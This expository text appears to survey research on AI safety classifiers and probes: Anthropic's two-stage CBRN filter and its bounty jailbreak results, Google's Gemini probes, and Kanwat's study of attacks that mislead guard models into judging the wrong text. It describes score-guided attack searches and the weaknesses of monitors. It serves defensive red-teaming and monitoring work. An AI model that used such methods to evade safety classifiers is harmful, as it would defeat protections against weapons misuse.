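Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that protects Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They train it on conversations that language models generate from a written set of rules, called a constitution, so people don't have to label each one. Training the activation probe on more than a quarter of this dataset didn't improve it.

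The finished system works in two stages:

1. A linear probe reads Claude's activations as it writes an answer. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.
2. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Before the adaptive test, the team tried several combinations on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier human attacks. The best probe on its own missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks, and combining it with the small classifier worked better. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two fine-tuned classifiers, so one could often catch attacks the other missed. The team chose the combination weights on the test data, which may slightly overstate the improvement.

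For the adaptive test, the team gave people access to the protected model and eight forbidden questions, and offered bounties of up to $35,000. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The table compares the final system with three earlier ones.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
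|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs only about one fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Over a month, it flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, a little more than the two systems before it. Its false alarms can't have exceeded that share.

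The improvement in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and took 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the bounties and replaced half of the questions after testing the first two systems.

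Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on all eight questions, for the final system. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system might have similar weaknesses that human attackers did not find in 1,736 hours.

Even a successful attack may make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that had worked against the oldest system. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. They warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

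Anthropic's training data alone can't account for the difference between one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and a success rate of 71%, because the tests and classifiers also differed. McKenzie and colleagues used an automated attack and counted each request separately, whereas Anthropic's attackers had to find one method that worked on most of the questions. Anthropic's classifiers are also private, cover a narrower set of harms and read the request together with the answer.

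Google's experience suggests that plentiful data is not enough to stop attackers who adapt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google has deployed in its chatbot, Gemini, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes did about as well as a prompted Gemini model at a tiny fraction of the cost. But the paper reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and cites work arguing that doing so may be impossible. The probes' task is particularly difficult because harmful requests closely resemble requests from people who defend computer networks.

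### Training on a list of known attacks

A classifier trained on examples of attacks can also seem robust to new ones. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) studied attacks that lead a guard model to judge a harmless part of a text and overlook the harmful part. To make the 3-billion-parameter Shieldstral guard resist these attacks, Kanwat trained it on 16,250 examples: 5,000 texts, each in its original form and two altered versions, and 1,250 harmless texts laid out similarly to the attacks.

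The training needed no new human labels. For each example, the original guard supplied the target score:

target = max(score of the whole text, highest score of any part).

If a harmful request scores 0.95 alone and the harmless text added to it scores 0.02, the trained guard should give the combination at least 0.95. This teaches the guard to take account of harm anywhere in a text, but not to recognise harm that the original guard missed. Both versions caught only about 47% of unaltered harmful texts.

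Kanwat excluded some families of attack from training, along with the wording used to test them. These attacks got past the original guard 75% of the time and the trained guard 0.8% to 1.6% of the time. He then ran two searches on 50 harmful texts that the guard flagged when unaltered. One tried 684 variants from a list, and the other used the guard's score to guide up to 300 attempts per text. In a further version of the defence, he marked the start and end of the user's text with tokens that users can't type.

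| Guard | Held-out families, attacks that got through | Search through a list | Search guided by scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Trained | 0.8–1.6% | 4 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Trained, with markers | 0.9% | 4 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

The trained guard stopped about 99% of unfamiliar static attacks but almost none of the attackers who could read its scores. Feedback from the scores may not explain the whole difference, because the guided search also used material that the listed variants did not include. The guided search succeeded on 47 texts, and on 26 of these a similar search got past the guard without using this type of attack, which suggests that much of the remaining weakness is more general.

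Kanwat limits his claim to the attack families he listed, placed in one position within the text, and does not claim general robustness. He advises operators to train their guard but never to act on its verdict alone. He discloses that he added the guided search and the test with held-out wording after seeing a first round of results. In a smaller test on Llama Guard 3 1B, training cut the attacks' success rate on held-out families from 82% to 2.5%, but raised the false alarm rate on harmless texts with an attack-like form from 2.4% to 22.5%.

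### How defenders can respond

An operator can make adaptive attacks harder without improving the classifier. The table shows how well four such measures work when the classifier is private, when its weights are public, and when the attacker runs the main model.

| Measure | Private classifier, hosted service | Public classifier, hosted service | Attacker runs the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide which component blocked | Removes useful feedback | Mostly fails, because the attacker can test the classifier separately | No effect |
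| Limit queries | Slows the search | Limits only attempts on the live service | No effect |
| Close accounts | Interrupts people who trigger many blocks | Misses practice done offline | No effect |
| Update after detection | Blocks further use of a known attack | Works until attackers obtain the new version | No effect |

McKenzie and colleagues suggest making all refusals look alike, for instance by having the main model write them, to hide which component blocked a request. The system should also run every stage even after an early one has flagged the request, because otherwise the response time can reveal which stage stopped it. That would lose some of the computing savings of a staged design. Similar-looking refusals also make the service less helpful to someone whose harmless request was blocked, since the refusal can't explain what went wrong.

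Query limits and account closures depend on telling attackers from ordinary users. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attack attempts, they included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a hundred times the refusal rate in general traffic. Over 200 requests, a participant above that threshold would trigger more than ten refusals, while an ordinary user would trigger 0.1 on average. But if the classifier had a false alarm rate of 5%, an ordinary user would also trigger about ten. An operator with few labels may not know the false alarm rate accurately enough to close accounts based on refusal counts.

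Averages also hide users whose work repeatedly triggers false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their fine-tuned classifiers did, so a biologist could easily look like an attacker. But an attacker who has prepared offline may need too few live queries to stand out.

Updating a classifier after detecting an attack, as in rapid response, can work even when its base model is public, provided the operator keeps the new LoRA weights or soft prompt private. The update may need human labels. Piet and colleagues retrained two small jailbreak detectors on true labels, and both caught at least 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate. When they used the detectors' own labels instead, retraining the whole model improved one detector by about a point over its original version, while retraining only the final classification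 layer made the other about a point worse. If the developer of a public guard model releases an update, each operator has to install it, and attackers can download it and practise against the new version.
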